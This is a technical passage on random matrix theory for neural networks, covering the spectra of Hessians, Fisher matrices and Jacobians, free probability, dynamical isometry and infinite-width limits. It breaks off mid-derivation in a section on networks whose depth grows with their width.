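# Random matrix theory of neural network Hessians, Fisher matrices and Jacobians: what the infinite-width results assume and what they miss

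## The matrices, their eigenvalues and the infinite-width limit

Random matrix theory studies large matrices with random entries, and above all their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The physicist Eugene Wigner applied the theory to heavy atomic nuclei. Nobody could solve the equations for so many interacting particles, so he replaced the matrix that sets a nucleus's energy levels with a random matrix of the same symmetry. Granziol (2020) recounts in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* that the spacings between the random matrix's eigenvalues agreed very well with experiment.

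A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm tunes to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. In the lecture slides *Understanding and Improving Deep Learning with Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington (2017) argued for modelling this function with random matrices, as Wigner modelled the nucleus. Pennington's reasons were that an exact theory of deep learning is probably out of reach or would tell us little, that the parameters start out random, and that training may add only a low-rank change, one confined to a few directions. Networks do start with random parameters, but it is a conjecture that training leaves most of the randomness in place.

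### The matrices of one small network

Take a network with one layer of hidden units between its input and its output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden units computes a weighted sum of them, with weights $w_i$, and applies a fixed activation function $\phi$, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). The weights $a_i$ combine the results into one output $f(x)$. The width is $m$, and all the weights form a parameter vector $\theta$ with $P=m(d+1)$ entries. For $N$ training samples with targets $y_n$, the output errors are $r_n=f(x_n)-y_n$, and the squared loss is $L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_n r_n^2$.

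The parameter Jacobian $J$ has one row per sample and one column per parameter. Row $n$ holds the derivatives of $f(x_n)$. The entry for $a_i$ is $\phi(w_i\cdot x_n)$, and the entry for the $j$-th weight of unit $i$ is $a_i\phi'(w_i\cdot x_n)x_{nj}$. If the network has $K$ outputs, $J$ has $K$ rows per sample.

The Hessian $H$ is the $P\times P$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. The chain rule splits it in two:

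$$H=\underbrace{\frac1N J^\top J}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_n r_n\nabla^2_\theta f(x_n)}_{E}$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ contains only first derivatives of the output. It is a matrix times its own transpose, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank is at most the number of samples times the number of outputs. With two inputs, three hidden units and four samples, for example, $G$ is a $9\times9$ matrix with at least five zero eigenvalues. The residual matrix $E$ weights the second derivatives of the output by the output errors. Any negative eigenvalue of $H$ must come from $E$.

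A network small enough to do by hand shows both parts. Let it have one input, one hidden unit, and an activation function that does nothing, so that $f=awx$. Train it on the single sample $x=1$, $y=1$. The loss is $\frac12(aw-1)^2$, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w^2&aw\\aw&a^2\end{pmatrix}+(aw-1)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

At $a=w=1$ the fit is perfect, so the residual matrix is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. At $a=w=0$ the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero, so the Hessian equals the residual matrix and has eigenvalues 1 and −1. At $a=2$, $w=\frac12$ the fit is also perfect, but the larger eigenvalue is 4.25. Two parameter settings that give the same function can therefore have quite different Hessians.

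The Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix, comes from statistics. It requires reading the network as a probability model $p_\theta(y|x)$, and it measures how fast the model's distribution over outputs changes as the parameters change:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbb E_y\big[v_n(y)\,v_n(y)^\top\big]$$

Here $v_n(y)$ is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the log-probability that the model gives to output $y$ for input $x_n$. The average $\mathbb E_y$ is over the model's own output distribution, so it doesn't use the training labels.

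For squared loss, the matching model is a Gaussian with mean $f(x)$ and variance 1. The gradient of its log-probability is $(y-f)\nabla_\theta f$. Under the model, $(y-f)^2$ averages to 1, so the outer product of this gradient with itself averages to $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top$, and $F=G$.

Networks that sort inputs into $K$ classes usually turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, $q_k=e^{f_k}/\sum_l e^{f_l}$, and train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The Fisher matrix then takes a slightly different form, which Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, write with an extra matrix between the two Jacobians:

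$$F=\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top Q_nJ_n,\qquad (Q_n)_{kl}=q_k\delta_{kl}-q_kq_l$$

Here $J_n$ is the block of $K$ rows for sample $n$, and $\delta_{kl}$ is 1 when $k=l$ and 0 otherwise. $Q_n$ is also the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs, and it does not depend on the label. The Fisher matrix therefore still equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). This equality requires the outputs to be natural parameters of the probability model, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the general condition.

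The extra matrix $Q_n$ can change the curvature even when the Jacobian stays the same. With two classes at even odds, $Q_n$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0. Once the network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the larger eigenvalue drops to about 0.02, so the curvature can fall by a factor of 25. The residual matrix $E$ vanishes at a perfect fit under squared loss, but under cross-entropy the errors $q_k-y_k$ stay nonzero for any finite weights, so $E$ does not vanish even when the network classifies every training sample correctly.

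The phrase "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. Karakida and colleagues use it for the matrix $F$ above, because $F$ averages over actual inputs. Much of the machine-learning literature uses it for a matrix that also replaces the model's own outputs $y$ with the training labels. For squared loss this second matrix is $\frac1N\sum_n r_n^2\nabla f(x_n)\nabla f(x_n)^\top$, which is zero at a perfect fit, where the Hessian is not. Kunstner and colleagues warn that researchers who treat this matrix as the Hessian may draw wrong conclusions about a network's curvature.

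Multiplying the Jacobian by its transpose in the other order gives the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta=JJ^\top$. It has one row and one column per sample, and its entries are the inner products $\nabla_\theta f(x_n)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_{n'})$. If $JJ^\top u=\lambda u$ for some $\lambda\ne0$, then $J^\top J(J^\top u)=\lambda(J^\top u)$. So $\Theta$ and $J^\top J$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and for squared loss the nonzero eigenvalues of $G$ are those of $\Theta$ divided by $N$. A network with a million parameters and a thousand samples has a Gauss-Newton matrix with a million rows, but its nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from a kernel with a thousand rows. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses this smaller matrix under the name of the dual. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random hidden weights, Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues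 (2025), in *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks*, treat the relation between the two as a linear transformation and give explicit eigenfunctions for the major eigenvalues.

The input-output Jacobian holds the derivatives of the last-layer activations with respect to the input, with the parameters fixed. For the hidden layer described above, it is $DW$, where the rows of $W$ are the $w_i$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes $\phi'(w_i\cdot x)$. Each further layer multiplies this by another matrix of the same form. The Jacobian is usually not square, so researchers study its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose. They measure how much a signal is stretched or shrunk as it passes through the network, including the error signal sent backward during training.

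### What the eigenvalues control

The usual training method, gradient descent, moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss by a step size $\eta$. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, $L(\theta)=\frac12\theta^\top H\theta$. One step then takes $\theta$ to $(I-\eta H)\theta$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, this multiplies the coordinate by $1-\eta\lambda$. The coordinate shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so a positive eigenvalue requires $\eta<2/\lambda$. The tightest demand comes from the largest eigenvalue, which in this field goes by the name of sharpness:

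$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$$

With a sharpness of 2, a step size of 0.9 multiplies the error in the steepest direction by −0.8 at each step, and a step size of 1.1 multiplies it by −1.2. On a quadratic with only positive eigenvalues, gradient descent converges from every starting point if the step size is below the bound and diverges from almost every starting point if it is above. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) adds that it diverges from every starting point except the minimum itself if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the *smallest* eigenvalue. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and deep networks often cross the bound without diverging. This is called the edge of stability, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several versions of it for different training methods.

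The same factor explains slow training. With $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, the error along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}/1000$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes about 690 steps.

A zero eigenvalue corresponds to a flat direction, along which the loss does not change to second order. At $a=w=1$ in the two-parameter network, raising $a$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowering $w$ by $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by only $\varepsilon^4/2$. A negative eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves downward. At $a=w=0$ the gradient is zero, so gradient descent would not move, but raising both weights by $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^2$. Such points are saddle points, and the share of negative eigenvalues is the fraction of eigenvector directions that lead down from them. A point with zero gradient and only positive eigenvalues is a local minimum.

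### The semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws

The spectral density of a matrix is the distribution of its eigenvalues, each counted equally, and a histogram of the eigenvalues approximates it. For many kinds of random matrix, the spectral density approaches a fixed curve as the matrix grows, and a single large matrix is enough to approximate the whole curve.

Take a symmetric $n\times n$ matrix whose entries, apart from the symmetry, are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$. The semicircle law gives its limiting density:

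$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\sqrt{4\sigma^2-\lambda^2},\qquad |\lambda|\le2\sigma$$

Half the eigenvalues are negative, and in the limit none lie beyond $\pm2\sigma$. The variance of the matrix entries must shrink like $1/n$, or the eigenvalues would grow with the size of the matrix.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes sample covariance matrices. Let $X$ hold $N$ samples of $D$ variables, every entry independent with mean zero and variance 1, and form $\frac1N XX^\top$. The true covariance matrix is the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. If $D$ and $N$ both grow while $D/N$ stays at a ratio $c$, the eigenvalues of the sample version spread out:

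$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda-\lambda_-)(\lambda_+-\lambda)}}{2\pi c\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt c)^2$$

When $c$ exceeds 1 there are more variables than samples, and a share $1-1/c$ of the eigenvalues sits at exactly zero.

If $c=\frac14$, for example with 1,000 variables and 4,000 samples, the edges are $(1-\frac12)^2=0.25$ and $(1+\frac12)^2=2.25$. The true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the sample variance is near 2.25 in one direction and near 0.25 in another. Four samples per variable is far too few to estimate these variances accurately. With 10,000 samples per variable, the edges would be about 0.98 and 1.02.

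The exact distribution of the entries hardly matters. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, state the result for any independent entries with mean zero, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Independence matters more, and it is hard to justify for neural networks. The Gauss-Newton matrix has the form of a sample covariance matrix, with parameters as the variables, but the entries of a parameter Jacobian are products of shared factors. In the small network above, all $m(d+1)$ entries in a row depend on the same $d$ input numbers.

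### Outliers, and why a density cannot see them

Real data have structure, so suppose one direction of the true covariance has variance $\ell$ instead of 1. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, work out what happens to the largest sample eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_1\to\begin{cases}(1+\sqrt c)^2 & \text{if }\ell\le1+\sqrt c\\[4pt] \ell+\dfrac{c\,\ell}{\ell-1} & \text{if }\ell>1+\sqrt c\end{cases}$$

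At $c=\frac14$ the threshold is 1.5. A planted variance of 3 produces an outlier eigenvalue at $3+\frac{0.25\times3}{2}=3.375$, which is above the edge at 2.25 and overestimates the planted variance. A planted variance of 1.4 is below the threshold, so the top eigenvalue stays at 2.25, as it would for pure noise. At a variance of exactly 1.5 both formulas give 2.25, so the top eigenvalue changes continuously across the threshold.

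This switch is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché (BBP) transition. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2008) derives it for complex Gaussian data, along with the size of the random fluctuations on each side. The top eigenvalue fluctuates on a scale of $N^{-2/3}$ below the threshold and on the larger scale of $N^{-1/2}$ above it. For 4,000 samples of 1,000 variables, the formulas give scales of about 0.009 below the threshold and 0.046 above it when the planted variance is 3.

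The limits are close to simulated values even at modest sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples, with planted variances of 3 and 4, for which the predicted outlier eigenvalues are 3.75 and 4.667. Gaussian data gave 3.784 and 4.591, and data made only of 1s and −1s gave 3.757 and 4.666. With 100 variables and 200 samples, the Gaussian outliers were 3.554 and 4.662.

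The planted variance does not change the limiting spectral density. One eigenvalue among 1,000 is 0.1% of the distribution, and the share of any fixed number of outliers goes to zero as the matrix grows, so the Marchenko-Pastur curve is the right limit with or without them. Outliers still matter for training because the sharpness, which limits the step size, is the largest eigenvalue. If the two matrices at $c=\frac14$ were Hessians, they would have the same limiting density, but the step-size bound would be 0.59 with the planted variance of 3 and 0.89 without it. A calculation that gives the correct spectral density can therefore still give the wrong step-size bound. Trained networks commonly have such outliers beyond a bulk of small eigenvalues.

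### Sums and products of random matrices

Most derivations of these laws go through the Stieltjes transform, which packs a whole spectral density into one function of a complex number $z$:

$$s(z)=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(M-zI)^{-1}=\int\frac{\rho(\lambda)}{\lambda-z}\,d\lambda$$

The density is the imaginary part of $s$ just above the real line, divided by $\pi$. Working with $s$ helps because it often satisfies a simple equation when $\rho$ does not. For the Marchenko-Pastur law the equation is quadratic, $cz\,s^2-(1-c-z)s+1=0$. At $c=\frac14$ the expression under the square root in its solution is $(z-0.25)(z-2.25)$. This is negative only for $z$ between 0.25 and 2.25, so $s$ has an imaginary part and the density is positive on exactly that interval.

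The Hessian is a sum of matrices and the input-output Jacobian of a deep network is a product. In general the eigenvalues of two matrices do not determine those of their sum, because the answer depends on how the eigenvectors line up. Free independence is the condition that they line up in no special way. Write $\tau$ for the average eigenvalue in the limit of large size (the trace divided by the size), and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be polynomials. Then $A$ and $B$ are freely independent if

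$$\tau\big[p_1(A)\,q_1(B)\,p_2(A)\,q_2(B)\cdots\big]=0\quad\text{whenever every }\tau[p_i(A)]=\tau[q_i(B)]=0$$

Suppose $A$ and $B$ each have half their eigenvalues at 1 and half at −1. If $A=B$, the only eigenvalues of the sum are 2 and −2. If a random rotation is applied to the eigenvectors of $B$, the two matrices become freely independent, and the eigenvalues of the sum fill the interval from −2 to 2. This suggests a test for free independence that works on matrices met in practice, which is to rotate one of the pair at random and check whether the spectrum of the sum changes.

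Under free independence the separate spectra are enough. The R-transform of a matrix follows from its Stieltjes transform through $R(g)+1/g=z$, with $g=-s(z)$, and it adds:

$$R_{A+B}=R_A+R_B$$

The semicircle law has $R(g)=\sigma^2g$ and the Marchenko-Pastur law has $R(g)=1/(1-cg)$. The spectrum of their sum therefore comes from a cubic equation, and Pennington's lecture models the Hessian as just such a sum. For products the tool is the S-transform, $S(u)=\frac{1+u}{u\,M^{-1}(u)}$, where $M^{-1}$ is the inverse function of $M(z)=z\,g(z)-1$. It multiplies:

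$$S_{AB}=S_AS_B$$

The S-transform of the Marchenko-Pastur law is $1/(1+cu)$. For a product of independent random layers, we can therefore multiply simple fractions, then invert once to recover the density. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews both transforms and their use on networks.

### Two ways to let a network grow

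All of these results need something to go to infinity, and papers on neural networks differ in what they send there. In the infinite-width limit the number of hidden units grows while the depth stays fixed, and usually the numbers of samples and outputs as well. Divide the output of the small network by $\sqrt m$, as this literature does, and its neural tangent kernel becomes an average over hidden units:

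$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x')+a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big]$$

With random weights the terms are independent, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches a fixed number, with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. For a fixed set of samples, the whole kernel matrix becomes deterministic in the limit. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that the kernel also stays constant during training in this limit. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) extends the result by proving that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network is equivalent to a fixed kernel method. Training is called lazy when the parameters move so little that the kernel hardly changes. The opposite case is feature learning, in which the hidden representations change by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows.

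In the proportional limit, the width, the input dimension and the number of samples all go to infinity in fixed ratios, and small errors in a matrix's entries can still change its spectrum. In the earlier example with 1,000 variables and 4,000 samples, every entry of the sample covariance matrix is within a few hundredths of its true value, but the eigenvalues still run from 0.25 to 2.25 because a million small errors act together. Similarly, the spectrum of a kernel matrix over $N$ samples need not converge when $N$ grows in proportion to the width, even though each entry does.

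How to handle the activation function also depends on the size of its argument. Liao and Mahoney use tanh as an example. If its argument shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, tanh acts like the straight line $t$. If the argument stays random and of order one, as the input to a hidden unit usually does, the matching line is $0.606t$, which has the same mean as tanh and the same correlation with the argument. Replacing the curve with a line, and keeping higher-order terms where they matter, lets us apply the tools for sums and products to nonlinear networks.

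Neither limit describes any particular network. A network that is a few thousand units wide and trains on a million images has far more samples than units, whereas the infinite-width limit with a fixed sample has far more units than samples. The proportional limit keeps the ratio of samples to units, but the mathematics is harder, and most exact results in it concern networks with one hidden layer or weights that are still random. Some calculations fall between the two limits. Karakida and colleagues send the width to infinity with the number of outputs fixed, but let the number of samples either stay constant or grow with the width.

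## Exact calculations for the Jacobian of a randomly initialized network

To get the spectrum of a deep network's input-output Jacobian by multiplying S-transforms, we first need the distribution of the slopes $\phi'$ in each layer. The slopes depend on how large the inputs to the hidden units are.

### Signal variance and the critical line

Take a network of $L$ layers with $n$ units each ($L$ now counts layers and no longer stands for the loss):

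$$h^l=W^lx^{l-1}+b^l,\qquad x^l=\phi(h^l)$$

Draw the weights independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and the biases $b^l$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. Each entry of $h^l$ is then a sum of $n$ random terms plus a bias. In a wide network it is close to Gaussian, and its variance $q_l$ follows from the variance one layer earlier:

$$q_l=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,\xi)^2\big]+\sigma_b^2$$

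Here $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian variable. In many cases the variance settles near a fixed value $q^*$ within a few layers, and from then on every layer has the same distribution of slopes.

The mean squared slope decides what happens to the gradients:

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\xi)^2\big]$$

On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a backpropagated error signal by $\chi$, so $L$ layers multiply it by $\chi^L$. Over a hundred layers, $\chi=1.1$ enlarges it about 13,800 times, and $\chi=0.9$ shrinks it to less than 0.003% of its original value. The settings of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ with $\chi=1$ form the critical line, on which gradients neither explode nor vanish. The network also chaotically separates nearby inputs when $\chi>1$ and contracts them when $\chi<1$.

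A ReLU unit has slope 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$. Its only critical point is $\sigma_w^2=2$ with no bias, since any bias would make $q_l$ grow without bound. Tanh has a critical curve, which includes the points $(\sigma_w^2,\sigma_b^2)=(1.05,\,0.0000201)$ and $(2,\,0.104)$. As $\sigma_w^2$ falls toward 1 along this curve, $q^*$ falls toward zero.

### From the slopes to the whole spectrum

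On the critical line, the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian is 1 at any depth, but individual values can still be far from 1. For example, half of the squared singular values could be 0 and the other half 2. The stronger property that all singular values lie near 1 is called dynamical isometry. A network with this property roughly preserves the length of every error signal and the angles between error signals. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) calculated the entire spectrum to find out which networks have this property.

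Their derivation starts from the fact that the S-transform depends only on the traces of a matrix's powers. A trace stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so we can peel the layers off $JJ^\top$ one at a time. If the slopes and the weights are freely independent, each layer contributes the same two factors:

$$S_{JJ^\top}(u)=\big[S_{D^2}(u)\,S_{WW^\top}(u)\big]^L$$

To recover the density, we solve $z=\frac{1+u}{u\,S(u)}$ for $u=M(z)$.

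The easiest case is a linear network, $\phi(h)=h$, with Gaussian weights and $\sigma_w^2=1$. All slopes are 1, so they drop out. $WW^\top$ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with as many variables as samples, whose S-transform is $1/(1+u)$. The equation becomes

$$z=\frac{(1+u)^{L+1}}{u}$$

For $z$ far above the spectrum, $u$ is small and positive, and it grows as $z$ comes down. The right-hand side reaches its minimum at $u=1/L$. Just below that minimum the solution has to be complex, and this is where the density starts. The largest squared singular value is therefore

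$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}$$

The largest squared singular value is 4 at depth 1, which is the Marchenko-Pastur edge. It grows to about 28.5 at depth 10 and 273 at depth 100, and is close to $eL$ for large $L$. Expanding the same equation for small $u$ shows that the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance $L$. So at depth 100 the average gradient has the right size, but the network stretches some error signals more than 16-fold, and most singular values are close to zero.

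If the weight matrices are instead random orthogonal matrices (random rotations or reflections), their product is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1 at any depth.

### Why ReLU networks cannot be isometric

With ReLU units the advantage of orthogonal weights mostly disappears. One layer at the critical point has squared singular values of 0 for the units that are off and 2 for those that are on, and further layers spread them out more. Let $p$ be the share of units with slope 1, the others having slope 0. The S-transform of the squared slopes is then $(1+u)/(u+p)$. For orthogonal weights on the critical line, Pennington and colleagues obtain

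$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{L^L}{(L-1)^{L-1}}$$

once the network is deeper than $1/(1-p)$ layers. ReLU has $p=\frac12$ whatever the variance of its inputs. The largest squared singular value at depth 100 is then 270, hardly better than the 273 of a linear network with Gaussian weights.

Hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 alone and clips everything else, offers a way out. Its $p$ is the probability that a unit's input falls inside that interval, and this approaches 1 as $q^*$ shrinks. If $q^*$ is about 0.15, then $p$ is 0.99. The formulas give these values on the critical line:

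| Network | Variance of squared singular values | Largest at depth 10 | Largest at depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian weights | $L$ | 28.5 | 273 |
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | $2L$ | 54.4 | 544 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | $L$ | 25.8 | 270 |
| Hard tanh, $p=0.99$, orthogonal weights | $0.01L$ | 1.11 | 2.73 |

Simulated networks of width 1,000 match the predicted spectra closely.

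The follow-up by Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, extends the variance formula to any activation function:

$$\operatorname{Var}=L\left(\frac{\mathbb E[\phi'^4]}{\mathbb E[\phi'^2]^2}-1+g\right),\qquad g=\begin{cases}0&\text{orthogonal weights}\\1&\text{Gaussian weights}\end{cases}$$

The first two terms cancel only if all squared slopes are equal, so Gaussian weights give a variance of at least $L$ for every activation function. With orthogonal weights and a smooth sigmoid-shaped activation function, a small enough $q^*$ can make the variance at a given depth arbitrarily small. For a suitably scaled error function with $q^*=1/64$, the variance at depth 100 is about 0.11. If $q^*$ shrinks as the depth goes to infinity, the spectrum can converge to a fixed shape around 1.

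The drawback is that such a network starts out almost linear, because nearly all its units operate on the straight part of the activation function. How much this hurts the trained network is an empirical question.

### Two training experiments

Pennington and colleagues trained networks of depth 200 and width 400 on CIFAR-10. All the networks started on the critical line, so their Jacobian spectra had the same mean but different shapes. The activation functions were tanh with $\sigma_w^2=1.05$, tanh with $\sigma_w^2=2$, and ReLU, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 1,000 images per step, under four optimizers. They searched for the best learning rate for each combination and averaged the results over 30 random starts.

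Orthogonal tanh networks with the small $\sigma_w^2$ learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Comparing orthogonal and Gaussian weights in tanh networks is cleaner, because only the weights differ. The gap between them was large for $\sigma_w^2=1.05$ and small for $\sigma_w^2=2$, as the theory predicts, and in the first case it exceeded the differences between optimizers. For orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach about 25% accuracy grew only like $\sqrt L$, but 25% is low, so this result concerns the beginning of training. The isometry lasted for some time into training. Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked at a small nonzero $q^*$, so the networks closest to perfect isometry at the start were not the best.

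Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image and whose number of channels corresponds to the width. They found the same critical line for these networks, and also found that filters with evenly spread random weights erase spatial patterns as the depth grows. To prevent this, they set each filter to zero except at its centre, where they put a random orthogonal matrix over the channels. With this initialization and tanh units, they trained networks of 10,000 layers without any of the usual aids, reaching 99% test accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 82% on CIFAR-10.

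Xiao and colleagues also compared two 4,000-layer networks with the same weight variance on MNIST. The network with Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while the network with orthogonal weights passed 60% after a single pass through the data and reached 95% after 10,000 steps.

The extra depth did not improve accuracy, however. A 50-layer network that kept the images at higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, and Xiao and colleagues report that test performance levels off after tens or hundreds of layers. They conclude that architectural features such as residual connections and batch normalization probably do more than make training easier.

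### Residual networks

Most deep networks today, including the transformers behind language models, combine residual connections with some form of normalization, and few rely on critical orthogonal initialization. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Batch normalization, one form of normalization, rescales each unit's input using its mean and variance over the current batch.

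The same algebra explains part of why residual connections help. With a skip connection around every layer, the Jacobian is a product of factors $I+D^lW^l$. Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, gave the weights the smaller variance $\sigma_w^2/(nL)$, so that each of the $L$ layers makes only a small change. The S-transform of one layer is then about $1-\frac{\kappa}{L}(1+2u)$, where $\kappa$ is $\sigma_w^2$ times the mean squared slope, averaged over layers. Multiplying $L$ of these gives

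$$S_{JJ^\top}(u)=e^{-\kappa(1+2u)}$$

The depth has dropped out, and the activation function matters only through $\kappa$. The squared singular values lie between the edges

$$\lambda_\pm=\Big(1+\kappa\pm\sqrt{\kappa(2+\kappa)}\Big)\,e^{\pm\sqrt{\kappa(2+\kappa)}}$$

For $\kappa=0.125$ the edges of the squared singular value spectrum are 0.36 and 2.75, so all singular values lie between about 0.60 and 1.66, even with ReLU and Gaussian weights. The scaling by $1/L$ is essential. At $\kappa=10$ the upper edge is about 1.3 million.

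The formula already fits simulated networks with 10 layers of 500 units. Tarnowski and colleagues trained networks with a range of activation functions on CIFAR-10, setting $\kappa=0.125$ for each, and most had similar training curves. Training was much slower with the sigmoid, so the initial spectrum does not fully determine training speed. With batch normalization the equation keeps its form, but $\kappa$ then depends on how the normalized signals evolve from layer to layer, which they did not calculate.

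There is also evidence against treating isometry as the goal at ordinary depths. Chhaibi, Daouda and Kahn (2021), in *Free Probability for predicting the performance of feed-forward fully connected neural networks*, generated 200 random architectures, trained each on three image datasets and compared the accuracies with the spectra predicted before training. Test accuracy correlated with the 90th percentile of the squared singular values at 0.84 on MNIST, 0.81 on FashionMNIST and 0.75 on CIFAR-10, but had almost no correlation with the 10th percentile. Networks with more spread-out spectra tended to do better, as long as gradients neither exploded nor vanished, and some small networks with more spread-out spectra beat larger ones. Because the architectures differed in many respects, the correlation does not isolate the effect of the spectrum, but it fits poorly with a rule that every singular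 value should be 1. Isometry seems to matter most at depths where plain networks otherwise fail to train.

### Proving free independence

All of these calculations multiply S-transforms, which requires the slopes and the weights to be freely independent. At first sight the two are dependent, because the slopes in $D^l$ are a function of $W^lx^{l-1}$. Pennington and colleagues assumed free independence and checked the resulting spectra against simulations.

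This holds because the slopes depend on the $n^2$ entries of $W^l$ only through the $n$ numbers $W^lx^{l-1}$. Given those numbers, a Gaussian $W^l$ is the sum of a known rank-one matrix and a Gaussian matrix, independent of the slopes, that acts only on directions perpendicular to $x^{l-1}$. The rank-one matrix does not change the limiting spectral density.

For Gaussian weights, Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, turned this idea into a theorem that covers practically any architecture. As the width goes to infinity, the weight matrices become freely independent of all diagonal matrices that one can form by applying bounded functions to the inputs of the hidden units. For the Jacobian of a plain network, Yang's theorem has these conditions:

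- the weights are independent Gaussians, and nobody has trained them;
- the depth stays fixed while the width goes to infinity;
- the activation function has a bounded derivative, as ReLU and tanh do;
- the Jacobian belongs to one fixed input, and runs from the first hidden layer to the last.

The eigenvalue distribution of $J^\top J$ then converges, with probability 1, to the distribution computed from the S-transforms. Yang expects the same for independent weights that are not Gaussian but leaves the proof to future work.

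This did not cover orthogonal weights, the case that matters most for isometry. *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (Collins and Hayase, 2021) covers weight matrices drawn uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, up to a scale factor. The proof multiplies each weight matrix by a random rotation that leaves the current signal $x^{l-1}$ unchanged. This preserves the network's activations and the probability distribution of the weights. But the rotation randomizes every other direction, so the only remaining dependence between weights and slopes is confined to one row and column out of $n$. The theorem again concerns a single input and a fixed depth. It also sets the biases to zero, whereas a tanh network needs a small bias to stay on the critical line with $q^*>0$.

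Both results concern the spectral density, so they imply that a very wide linear Gaussian network of depth 100 has some squared singular values close to 273, but they do not rule out a few larger outliers. They also do not cover the case where the number of inputs grows with the width, as would be needed for a large training set.

### When depth grows with width

The theorems take the width to infinity first and only then let the depth grow large. In a real network both are finite, and the order of the limits affects the result. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) studies products in which the number of matrices and their size grow together, and derives the consequences for exploding and vanishing gradients.

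The effect is easy to calculate for a ReLU network with critical Gaussian weights. Send a vector $v$ of length 1 through the Jacobian of one layer. Its squared length becomes

$$\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,g_i^2$$

where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and the $s_i$ are fair coin flips, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. (The slopes depend on the weights, but since a weight and its negative are equally likely, we can replace them with independent coins.) This has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. Over many layers the random factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the squared length becomes approximately Gaussian:

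$$\ln\lVert Jv\rVert^2\;\approx\;\mathcal N\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2},\,\beta\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{5L}{n}$$

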